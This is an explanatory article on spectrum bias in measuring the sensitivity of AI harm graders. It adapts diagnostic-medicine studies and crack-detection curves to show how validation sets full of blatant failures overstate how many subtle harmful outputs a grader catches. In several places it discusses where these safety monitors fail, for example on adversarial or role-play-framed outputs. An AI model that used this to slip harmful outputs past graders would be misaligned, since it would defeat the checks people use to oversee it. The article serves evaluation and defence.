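# Spectrum bias in the validation of AI harm graders

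## What a harm grader's sensitivity is, and why it depends on the cases

A harm grader is a person, classifier or language model that decides whether an AI system's output is harmful. Developers and researchers use graders to estimate how often a system fails and to block harmful outputs before they reach a user. The reliability of the results depends largely on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs it catches. Evaluators measure sensitivity by running the grader on outputs that people have already judged as harmful or not. Spectrum bias is the error of assuming that the measured sensitivity holds for a different mix of outputs. The term comes from diagnostic medicine, where a test can do well on patients with advanced disease and badly on those with early disease.

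### From output to verdict

Most grading is automatic because there is too much for people to read. MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives 12,000 prompts to each system it tests with its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025). Human raters would usually give the best labels, but they cannot read every response, and their judgments are hard to repeat exactly. MLCommons therefore has a group of language models grade the responses and uses a small number of human ratings to check and improve the graders. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has also moved to automatic grading. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), manual evaluation in red-teaming has become prohibitively expensive. When Anthropic assessed the alignment of its model Claude Opus 5 in 2026, the company generated tens of thousands of transcripts, while experts read hundreds.

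An automatic grader receives text and returns a label. For example, the template in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of grading models from Alibaba, contains a safety policy, a list of unsafe categories and the conversation, followed by an instruction to assess only the assistant's last response. The model must answer Safe, Unsafe or Controversial and then name any categories that apply. Other guard models, as developers call these classifiers, differ mainly in their extra inputs and outputs. Among those in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Octopus also returns a numerical score and an explanation, and four others accept risk categories that the user defines.

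To compute accuracy, evaluators must count a verdict of Controversial as harmful or harmless, or else drop the output, which can bias the result. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, point out that leaving ambiguous results out of a study can make a medical test look better than it is, because the person reading the test would often have got those cases wrong.

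### The two-by-two table

A failure is an output that is actually harmful. Because evaluators can't observe directly whether an output is harmful, they use a validation set (called a calibration set in some papers), in which each output has both the grader's verdict and a trusted label, called the reference label. Reference labels usually come from human reviewers, often several per output. For the responses MLCommons used to tune its graders, the label was the majority vote of three raters.

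Two possible verdicts and two possible reference labels give a table with four cells. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety method for audio-language models, includes such a table. Human annotators labelled 500 responses without knowing the language-model judge's verdicts.

| | Grader: harmless | Grader: harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers: harmless | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Reviewers: harmful | 3 | 183 | 186 |

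Sensitivity is the share of failures that the grader flags, here 183 of 186, or 98.4%. The miss rate is the remainder, 3 of 186, or 1.6%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the grader leaves unflagged, here 271 of 314, or 86.3%. This grader errs heavily towards caution, flagging 226 responses where the reviewers found 186 failures.

A false negative rate should divide a grader's misses by the number of harmful responses, but some published rates divide by all responses. *SARSteer* does this in reporting a rate of 3 out of 500, though the error makes little practical difference with so few misses. It matters more in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), where experts checked a judge's verdicts on 270 responses and found 26 misses. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 divided by 270. A better estimate can be worked out from its other figures.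 The judge and the experts agreed on 234 responses, so the remaining 36 were 26 misses and 10 false alarms. Since 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, about 169 flags were correct. Adding the 26 misses gives about 195 harmful responses, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

Many machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall", and MLCommons calls the miss rate the "false-safe rate". More confusingly, some papers treat a good answer as the positive case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity as the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If incorrect answers are the failures, this specificity is the same measure as a harm grader's sensitivity. The judge in the paper's running example wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers, so its sensitivity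 to failures is 70%.

Evaluators can also trade one kind of error for the other. MLCommons uses an adjustable threshold in its graders and chose a combination that keeps the false-safe rate low but produces many false alarms. So a sensitivity figure depends on how the grader is set. It also depends on which failures the grader was tested on, which is easier to overlook.

### Sensitivity as an average

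It is natural to read 98.4% as a fact about the judge in *SARSteer*. It is a fact about that judge and those 186 failures together. Suppose the failures in a validation set fall into kinds: explicit threats, say, and bad financial advice, and working malware. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of the failures that belongs to each kind, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the probability that the grader flags a failure of that kind. Then the sensitivity over the whole set is

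Sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

with the shares adding up to one. The shares are the case mix of the failures. Change them and the sensitivity changes, even though nobody has touched the grader. The one exception is a grader that catches every kind equally often; then the mix makes no difference.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 gives a figure of this form. The company compiled examples for each category of harmful cyber activity and reported "overall recall", the share of harmful examples that its classifiers flagged across all the categories. If the company had compiled more examples of one category and fewer of another, the same classifiers could have had a different overall recall.

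*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares language-model judges on overtly harmful material and on advice in regulated fields. The judges did better at identifying explicit harm such as violence and were generally poor at spotting safety problems in fields such as finance. This gives a reason to doubt that s is the same for every kind of harm, but the study does not supply a value for each kind, because it had no reference labels and measured how consistent the judges were with themselves and with each other.

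Specificity is likewise an average, taken over the harmless outputs. In *SARSteer*, the judge tended to raise false alarms on safe responses that touched on a dangerous topic. The same judge would have had a higher specificity on a set with fewer such responses. Kohn and colleagues state the general rule for medicine, which is that sensitivity depends on the spectrum of disease and specificity on the spectrum of non-disease, including other illnesses that resemble the one being tested for.

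### The pregnancy test

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most of the women there are either definitely pregnant or, if they are friends and relatives who came along, very probably not, so they are easy to classify. The same test will appear to perform worse in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy.

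The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is general. Many conditions lie on a continuum, and doctors set a cutoff somewhere along it. A test measures the underlying quantity with some error. The same error can change the result for a patient near the cutoff but rarely does for a patient far from it. Accuracy therefore depends on how many patients in the sample are near the cutoff.

Harm in AI outputs can't be measured like a hormone level, but failures do differ in how conspicuous they are. A blatant failure is one whose harm is clear from the text itself, such as a response that explains how to hurt someone. A subtle failure is one whose harm a reader must infer using context, expertise or a long record of what the system did. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* describes its judge's 26 misses as subtle forms of harm that the human annotators caught. This fits the pregnancy-test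 analogy, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper doesn't report how many subtle failures the judge caught, so the judge's sensitivity to them can't be computed.

Spectrum bias is the error of assuming that accuracy measured on one mix of cases will hold for another. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect", because variation between groups is inherent in testing and not a mistake. Both terms are useful, since the effect is the variation itself and the bias is the failure to allow for it.

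### Errors that look similar

A small validation set produces sampling noise, which is a separate problem from spectrum bias. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends that researchers who propose a new attack or defence check a judge by hand on, for example, 100 outputs. If 30 of those outputs are failures and the grader flags 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. If it flagged 2,700 of 3,000 failures, the interval would narrow to between 89% and 91%.

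Adding more cases of the same kind reduces sampling noise but not spectrum bias. Three thousand blatant failures give a very precise estimate of how often the grader catches blatant failures. Lee and colleagues provide confidence intervals that account for noise in both the validation set and the test set. Their main analysis assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, though they later relax this assumption. Intervals calculated under that assumption do not widen merely because the new failures are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise separates sampling uncertainty from the systematic bias that can arise when researchers apply one set of error rates to several models, but the judge's real error rates differ between them.

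Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are failures, and people often confuse its effects with those of case mix. It affects the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged output is truly harmful. In the *SARSteer* table, 186 of 500 responses were failures, and 183 of the 226 flags (81%) were correct. If the grader had the same sensitivity (98.4%) and specificity but only 1% of responses were failures, which is realistic for a well-trained model, only about 7% of flags would be correct. False alarms on harmless outputs would far outnumber the failures it caught.

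Adjusting for prevalence does not remove spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In that sample, about 96% of positive results would be correct. The doctor knows that only about 10% of his own patients with the relevant symptoms have a bacterial infection, so he recalculates and gets 78%. But a second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make only half of his positive results correct. Lower prevalence explains the drop from 96% to 78%. The further drop to 50% comes from the change in patients, and he could not have calculated it from the first study's figures.

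Prevalence and the mix of borderline and clear cases often change together, because a population with little disease may also have a larger share of borderline cases among those who have it. This is a reason to distinguish them explicitly.

Verification bias arises when investigators establish the truth mainly for cases that tested positive and leave the unchecked cases out. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children in which pain in the lower right abdomen seemed to be 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis. Every child in the study had undergone an appendectomy, and doctors rarely operate on a child without that pain. The study therefore left out most children who had appendicitis without the typical pain, which raised the measured sensitivity. It also left out healthy children without the pain, which lowered the measured specificity.

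The equivalent in harm grading occurs when reviewers read mostly the responses the grader flagged. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* caught about 169 harmful responses and missed about 26. If reviewers had read every flagged response but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, they would have found perhaps three of the misses. Counting only the responses they had read, they would have reported a sensitivity of about 98%, when the full sample gives about 87%. This error can occur even if the sample has the right mix of cases. Reviewers can correct it by reading a random sample of the unflagged responses and weighting the results to account for the sampling. Spectrum bias, by contrast, can remain even when reviewers check every response, if the sample has the wrong mix of cases.

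### What a figure of 90% leaves open

Suppose a grader catches 90% of the failures in a large validation set that reviewers have checked in full. Its sensitivity will also be 90% on new failures if the different kinds of failure occur in the same proportions as in the validation set, or if the grader catches every kind equally well. Otherwise, its sensitivity may differ.

There are reasons to expect the proportions to change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that adversarial prompts can produce distorted outputs unlike the standard harmful responses on which developers train judges, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* raises the same concern about new defences. Training also changes the proportions. Anthropic found that in several domains, Claude Opus 5's remaining failures were concentrated in requests that looked benign, such as those framed as a mockup or role-play.

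Suppose a grader catches 90% of the failures in its validation set. This sensitivity is an average over the kinds of failure in the set, so the grader's sensitivity on a new mix of the same kinds must lie somewhere between its worst rate and its best. We can't infer from the 90% how low the worst rate is, or how well the grader catches kinds of failure that were absent from the validation set.

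## What medical testing found about accuracy and case mix

Doctors learned that a test's accuracy depends on the patients it is used on after several promising tests had failed. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why doctors had welcomed so many new tests and later found them worthless. They reviewed published evaluations and identified two problems. Some investigators had studied too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease, which can make sensitivity and specificity look too high. Others had not kept the test and the diagnosis independent, so knowing one could influence the other. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) repeat Ransohoff and Feinstein's example of the second problem, a study comparing ultrasound with X-rays of the veins. The investigators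 did not say that they had read the X-rays without knowing the ultrasound results.

### Two tests that disappointed

Ransohoff and Feinstein used two tests to illustrate the pattern of early optimism and later disillusionment. In the nitroblue tetrazolium test, white blood cells turn a dye blue, which doctors hoped would reveal bacterial infections. The other test measured carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel cancers and some other tumours release into the blood.

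Thomson, Krupey and colleagues (1969), in *The radioimmunoassay of circulating carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, described a blood test that could detect 2.5 nanograms of the protein CEA per millilitre. They found CEA in 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer, a sensitivity of 97% (95% confidence interval about 86% to over 99%). But these patients had already been diagnosed, and a screening test has to find cancers that nobody has noticed yet.

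Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, ran the CEA test on blood samples collected in 1969 from 956 elderly residents of Busselton, Western Australia, and followed the residents' health records for four years. Of the 44 people who tested positive, 6 died of cancers associated with CEA. Of the 912 who tested negative, 18 developed such cancers. The test therefore flagged 6 of the 24 people (25%) whose records showed these cancers.

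That 25% isn't directly comparable with the 97% because Stevens and colleagues used a higher cutoff of 5 nanograms and counted several kinds of cancer, and some of the 18 people may not have had a tumour in 1969. Their study also showed that heavy smokers set off false alarms in an ordinary population, since they made up 15 of the 44 people who tested positive. Stevens and colleagues concluded that screening with CEA alone should wait for a more sensitive and specific test.

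The later paper *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125* allows a closer comparison. It reports CEA levels in blood that people gave before they were diagnosed with colorectal cancer, with results for both cutoffs.

| Time before diagnosis | Sensitivity at 5 ng/ml | Sensitivity at 2.5 ng/ml |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 57.5% |
| 1–2 years | 14% | 37.8% |
| 2–3 years | 11% | 30.6% |
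| 3–4 years | 3% | 26.3% |

At a cutoff of 2.5 nanograms, the level Thomson and colleagues could detect, the test caught 57.5% of cancers in the year before diagnosis. This lower cutoff also produced more false alarms, with a specificity of 81% to 88%, compared with 92% to 98% at the higher cutoff. The samples are small (about 40 cancers in the final year), and laboratories have changed how they measure CEA since 1969, so some of the gap may have other causes. Those causes make it harder to explain why the test caught steadily fewer cancers at longer times before diagnosis, because the investigators used the same test and cutoff within each column.

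Cancer stage also seems to affect accuracy, though perhaps less than one might expect. In *Head‐to‐head comparison of the diagnostic value of fecal and serum carcinoembryonic antigen* (2026), the blood test found 52.5% of colorectal cancers at a specificity of 85%. A randomly chosen patient with early-stage cancer (stages 0 to II) had an 80% chance of having a higher CEA level than a randomly chosen person without cancer. For late-stage cancer (stages III and IV), the chance was 86%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Stage alone doesn't seem to explain the early optimism about CEA.

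### One test, two groups of patients

The cleanest way to study case mix is to compare different patients given the same test in the same place. Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, did this with the urine dipstick, a strip that changes colour when a sample contains signs of a urinary tract infection. They enrolled 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the test, the clinician wrote down the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of an infection. Technologists who didn't know these estimates then ran the dipstick and a laboratory culture, which served as the reference label.

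Among the 107 patients whose estimated probability of infection was above 50%, the dipstick had a sensitivity of 92% (95% confidence interval 82% to 98%). These patients had many of the typical symptoms. Among the other 259, sensitivity was 56%, and the upper limit of the interval was 79%, so the two intervals do not overlap. If each group had supplied half of the infected patients, pooling them would have given a sensitivity of 74%, too low for the first group and too high for the second. A study that enrolled only people with obvious symptoms would have found a sensitivity close to 92%. Lachs and colleagues suggest that such differences in patients may explain why earlier studies of the dipstick disagreed.

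*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) found a similar gap for the Pap smear, which detects abnormal cells in the cervix. The data covered 1,781 women, some who had come for a routine smear and others who had been referred to a clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. Doctors examined every woman's cervix and took a biopsy if they saw anything abnormal.

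| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Women with disease | 70 (5%) | 285 (62%) |
| Sensitivity, ordinary reading | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity, ordinary reading | 94% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, blinded reading | 75% | 89% |
| Specificity, blinded reading | 92% | 77% |

The pathologist knew the woman's history in an ordinary reading, but in the blinded reading two pathologists worked separately without it and then settled any disagreements. The gap in sensitivity between the two settings fell from 23 percentage points to 14 in the blinded reading. Part of the original gap seems to have come from the readers, who were probably quicker to call a smear abnormal when they knew the woman had been referred. The blinded reading also added a second reader, so it's unclear exactly how much of the change came from hiding the history. The two groups of women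 also differed in ways that could produce the remaining 14-point gap. Smears were much more sensitive in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus, the virus that causes cervical cancer (95%, against 64% in women who tested negative), and Elie and Coste treat the virus as a marker of how severe the abnormality is.

### Removing the borderline cases

These comparisons rely on groups that differed naturally. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) instead created the difference by deleting the borderline cases from a sample, then recalculated accuracy.

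Public health researchers had reason to doubt the published accuracy figures for Covid antibody tests. In early 2020, developers needed blood samples that certainly contained antibodies and samples that certainly did not, so they used blood from patients with symptoms and a positive virus test, some of them in hospital, and blood stored from before the pandemic. Roche, for example, validated one of its tests on 204 samples from 69 infected patients and 5,272 samples taken before December 2019. Researchers then used such tests on whole populations, which included people who had been infected without becoming ill.

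Einhauser and colleagues selected 856 people from a random sample of 4,185 residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county with a severe first wave. About half of the 856 had tested positive on at least one antibody test, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full sample. As the reference, they measured how far each person's blood could be diluted and still block half of the virus from infecting cells. A value of 20 or more counted as positive. They then removed the 241 people with values between 1 and 100, which left 615 people who were clearly positive or clearly negative.

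| Test | Sensitivity, all 856 | Sensitivity, 615 clear-cut cases | Sensitivity in the developer's own validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 96% |

The measured accuracy of all four tests improved, although the tests themselves did not change. The share of positives missed fell from 14.7% to 4.1% for the YHLO test and from about 6% to zero for the Roche nucleoprotein test. Specificity rose by less than 0.3 percentage points for each test, partly because it was already close to 99% or higher. The figures for clear-cut samples are close to the developers' own, as we would expect if the developers had validated their tests mostly on such samples.

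The improvement was smallest for the test licensed last. Einhauser and colleagues connect this with the supply of blood samples, because later developers had access to samples from a wider range of patients.

Einhauser and colleagues fixed the range of cases to delete in advance and ran the analysis once, which kept them from adjusting the range until they got a dramatic result. However, the reference measurement is most likely to put blood on the wrong side of the cutoff when its value is close to 20. Some of the antibody tests' apparent misses may therefore have been errors in the reference, and deleting the borderline cases would have removed those as well. The experiment shows how much a clear-cut sample can raise measured accuracy, but the tests' own difficulty with borderline blood may account for only part of the rise.

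### How often accuracy changes

Researchers have compared large numbers of published studies to find out how common the problem is, since a few examples can't establish that. They often use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. It is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16.

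Pavlou and colleagues cite a 1999 review of 184 studies. In it, the diagnostic odds ratio was about three times as high when investigators recruited sick patients and healthy controls separately as when they recruited everyone from one clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling our example test's odds ratio from 16 to 48 could raise its sensitivity and specificity from 80% to about 87%, which would cut the miss rate from 20% to about 13%.

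The usual explanation is that separate recruitment produces unusually clear cases. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* notes that doctors use tests on people whose condition is unknown, while these studies start with people whose condition is already known. Pavlou and colleagues describe the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". They add that developers of AI systems for reading medical images still commonly use this design for a first validation because it is convenient.

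A 2006 analysis of 31 meta-analyses, containing 487 studies, examined the effect of the most extreme design, comparing severe cases with healthy controls. In studies with this design, the diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high as in other studies. This was the largest effect in the analysis but also one of the least certain. Its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the data are compatible with no inflation. Only five studies used the design, and they covered two tests. The design greatly inflated accuracy for a laboratory test for bacterial infection, but had a much smaller effect for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

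The same analysis found firmer evidence that a milder form of selection raises measured accuracy. Studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in turn had odds ratios about 50% higher, perhaps because investigators had left out complicated cases. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of emergency clinicians using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70%, while studies that picked their patients less systematically reported 100%.

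Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 analysis, the odds ratio was about half as high when investigators enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the test rather than because of their symptoms. Patients who obviously have a disease may go straight to treatment, and patients who obviously don't may never be referred, which would leave mostly doubtful cases in the sample. A larger analysis, covering 49 meta-analyses and 705 studies, found no statistically significant effect of recruiting patients and controls separately. The effects of study design varied so much between tests that the average was not very informative.

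*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* finds consistent evidence for the effects of separate recruitment and disease severity, which were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. But the review counted how many studies provided evidence of an effect, which doesn't measure how large the effect usually is. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a difference between patients than the absence of one.

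Researchers have also tested whether accuracy changes with prevalence, on the theory that places with more disease see different kinds of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that examined this across 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity, specificity or both in 8 of the 23. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose, and sensitivity showed no significant overall trend.

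In individual meta-analyses, accuracy could vary greatly with prevalence. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% in the study with the lowest prevalence (25%) to 98% in the study with the highest (82%), while specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Only one other meta-analysis showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity. Usher-Smith and colleagues write that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. The pooled results support only their claim about specificity.

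This does not contradict the findings for the dipstick. Prevalence is a poor substitute for severity, since two clinics can have the same share of sick patients while one sees mostly early disease and the other mostly advanced disease. The reviewers also had to exclude studies that recruited patients and controls separately, because investigators choose the prevalence in those studies. And with as few as ten studies in some of the meta-analyses, the review could easily have missed a real association. Still, it is a good reason to check whether a particular test loses sensitivity in a new population rather than assume that every test does.

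### "Bias" or "effect"

Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase "spectrum bias", as Usher-Smith and colleagues point out. Other writers took it from their discussion, and some have since objected to it. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, argue that differences between groups of patients are not a bias if investigators analyse them properly. They recommend calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group (stratified analysis) and propose the term "spectrum effect". Pavlou and colleagues also report an argument for this term: an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group.

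Others have kept the word "bias". Kohn and colleagues list spectrum bias as one of five main kinds of bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy. Willis, in *Spectrum bias*, defines it as the effect of a change in the mix of patients on a test's performance, and considers it from the position of general practitioners. They need to know how the test performs on patients like the one they are seeing, but studies tend to report a weighted average over a broad population.

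The dipstick study supports Mulherin and Miller's point. Although its title includes "spectrum bias," both sensitivities it reports are correct for the patients they were measured in, and no improvement in study design would make the dipstick equally sensitive in both groups.

A sensitivity that is correct in one setting can still give a wrong estimate in another. Suppose the organisers of the Pap smear screening programme had used the referral clinic's sensitivity of 93%. The ordinary readings found 49 of the 70 women with disease, a sensitivity of 70%. The organisers would have divided 49 by 0.93 and concluded that about 53 women had the disease, 17 fewer than the true number.

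Stratified analysis can prevent this error only if the investigators recorded the relevant characteristic and had enough patients in each subgroup. Mulherin and Miller acknowledge that sample size is the main limit. In the Pap smear data, only 70 of the 1,320 women in the screening group had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity in that group runs from about 58% to 79%.

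Elie and Coste define the two terms differently. They use "spectrum effect" when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and "spectrum bias" only when the likelihood ratios also differ. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result changes the odds that a patient has the disease. For a positive result, it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. In the ordinary readings of the Pap smear, it was 12.3 in the screening group and 2.3 in the referral clinic. An abnormal smear was therefore much stronger evidence of disease in the screening group, even though the smear missed a larger share of cases there.

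This definition suits a doctor deciding what to do about one patient after a test result, but it suits someone who wants to know how many cases a test has missed less well. For example, a test might have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in one group, and a sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 95% in another. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 9 in both groups, but the miss rate is 10% in the first and 55% in the second. The likelihood ratio for a negative result would differ between the groups, since the two ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity. A researcher who looked only at positive results would therefore find no spectrum bias, despite the difference in miss rates.

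## How the case mix sets the measured sensitivity

We can calculate exactly how far a validation set overstates a grader's sensitivity if we know how often the grader catches each kind of failure and how common each kind is. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the shares of each kind among the failures in the validation set, and d₁, d₂ and so on their shares among the failures that the AI system produces in use. With s₁, s₂ and so on again standing for the grader's sensitivity to each kind, subtracting one weighted average from the other gives

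Overstatement = (v₁ − d₁)s₁ + (v₂ − d₂)s₂ + … + (vₙ − dₙ)sₙ

The sum is positive when the validation set has too many of the failures that are easy for the grader to detect, and negative when it has too many of the hard ones.

### A hundred failures

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, including 40 blatant failures and 60 subtle ones. The grader flags 95% of the blatant failures and 30% of the subtle ones (invented rates, chosen for easy arithmetic). It catches 38 blatant failures and 18 subtle ones, or 56 of the 100, so its real sensitivity is 56%.

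An evaluator then measures the same grader on a validation set in which 90% of the failures are blatant. The measured sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, or 88.5%. The formula for the overstatement gives the same gap directly:

(0.9 − 0.4) × 0.95 + (0.1 − 0.6) × 0.30 = 0.475 − 0.150 = 0.325

The evaluator expects the grader to miss 11 or 12 of the 100 failures, but it misses 44. With only two kinds of failure, each ten-point increase in the share of blatant ones raises the measured sensitivity by 6.5 percentage points.

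| Blatant share of the failures in the validation set | Measured sensitivity | Error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | −26 |
| 40% (the real mix) | 56% | 0 |
| 60% | 69% | +13 |
| 90% | 88.5% | +32.5 |
| 100% | 95% | +39 |

The weights in these averages are shares of the failures, which can differ greatly from shares of all outputs. In Elie and Coste's Pap smear data, most of the women had come for routine screening, but most of those with disease came from the referral clinic. Pooling the ordinary readings therefore gives a sensitivity of about 88%, much closer to the clinic's figure than to the screening figure. Similarly, a validation set could consist mostly of ordinary conversations and still take most of its failures from a small batch of deliberate attacks.

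An average sensitivity may also not apply to any individual case. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of rheumatoid arthritis. About 80% of people with the disease have an antibody called rheumatoid factor in their blood. A test that detected the antibody perfectly would have a sensitivity of 80%, but no patient would have an 80% chance of a positive result, because the test would always be positive in patients with the antibody and negative in the rest. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common in patients who fall ill at an older age, so the test's sensitivity would depend on the ages of the children tested.

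### From two kinds of failure to a curve

Real failures don't divide neatly into blatant and subtle. A more realistic model gives each failure a degree of conspicuousness, x, which nobody observes directly (statisticians call this a latent trait). The grader forms a noisy impression of it, z = x + e, where e is a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The grader flags the output if z is above a threshold t. The probability that it flags a failure of conspicuousness x is then

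D(x) = Φ((x − t) / σ)

where Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below u. This is the grader's detection curve. It has the shape of a stretched S. The grader flags a failure exactly at the threshold half the time, a failure one σ above it 84% of the time, and a failure one σ below it 16% of the time.

The overall sensitivity is the average height of this curve over the failures in the set. If f(x) describes how the failures are distributed along the scale, the weighted sum becomes an integral:

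Sensitivity = ∫ D(x) f(x) dx

Changing the case mix changes f but not D. In the example of 100 failures, the blatant ones would sit 1.64σ above the threshold and the subtle ones 0.52σ below it. The grader's sensitivity can differ between two sets of failures with the same average position. The 100 failures average 0.34σ above the threshold, where the grader would catch 63% of failures, but it catches only 56% of the 100.

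The model also implies that making a grader more consistent can lower its real sensitivity while raising its measured sensitivity. Suppose a developer scores each output four times and averages the scores. If the errors are independent, this halves σ. The grader now catches nearly all blatant failures but only 15% of subtle ones, because random error pushes fewer of them over the threshold. Its real sensitivity falls from 56% to 49%. On the validation set, where 90% of failures are blatant, its sensitivity rises from 88.5% to 91%, so the developer would think the change had helped.

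Lowering the threshold works better. If the developer keeps the original noise and lowers t by one σ, the grader catches 99.6% of blatant failures and 68% of subtle ones. Real sensitivity rises to 81% and measured sensitivity to 96.5%, which halves the gap between them. The grader also wrongly flags more harmless outputs.

### One hump or two

Usher-Smith and colleagues used a model of this kind to simulate a medical test, following an approach that Brenner and Gefeller published in 1997. Each simulated person has a true value X, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if X is 7 or more. The test measures X with some error. The researchers then changed how X was distributed in the population.

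In one scenario, X followed a single bell curve. The researchers made the disease rarer by sliding the whole curve down while keeping the cutoff at 7. Sensitivity fell because a larger share of the people who still had the disease were just above the cutoff. In the other, the distribution had two humps, with most healthy people well below the cutoff and most sick people well above it.

| When 20% of people have the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
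| --- | --- | --- |
| One hump | 85% | 95% |
| Two humps | 98% | 99% |

The test missed 15% of sick people in one population and 2% in the other, although the disease was equally common in both. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a two-humped distribution could arise when investigators recruit patients and healthy controls separately. Einhauser and colleagues deliberately produced a similar shape by deleting the borderline blood samples from their antibody study.

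A harm grader's sensitivity to subtle failures can be lower than this simulation suggests. In the simulation, X determines both who has the disease and what the test measures. If the test uses the same cutoff as the disease, and its errors are as likely to be too high as too low, everyone with the disease has at least a 50% chance of a positive result. Harm graders have no such minimum, because a harmful output can look harmless and score far below the grader's threshold. The 30% sensitivity to subtle failures in our example could not occur in the simulation under those conditions.

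### Flaw size in metal

Engineers look for cracks in aircraft parts using non-destructive testing, methods such as ultrasound, dyes and electric currents that find flaws without damaging the part. They have long plotted detection as a curve against flaw size. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook for evaluating these methods, defines the probability of detection, POD(a), as the fraction of flaws of size a that inspectors can expect to find. It treats this as another name for sensitivity, always at a stated flaw size.

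AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on designing structures that tolerate damage, derives the curve from the signal that an inspection instrument produces. The signal, written â, grows with the size of the crack but varies between cracks of the same size. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship is often close to a straight line with random scatter:

ln â = B₀ + B₁ ln a + δ

Here B₀ and B₁ are constants estimated from test pieces with cracks of known size, and δ is random error with standard deviation σ_δ. The system reports a crack when â exceeds a threshold, â_dec. The probability of this is

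POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ) / σ), with μ = (ln â_dec − B₀) / B₁ and σ = σ_δ / B₁

This equation is the same as the grader's detection curve, except that the logarithm of crack size replaces conspicuousness. In AFGROW's example, engineers set the threshold at a signal of 165 so that the system would find 90% of cracks 13 thousandths of an inch deep (about a third of a millimetre).

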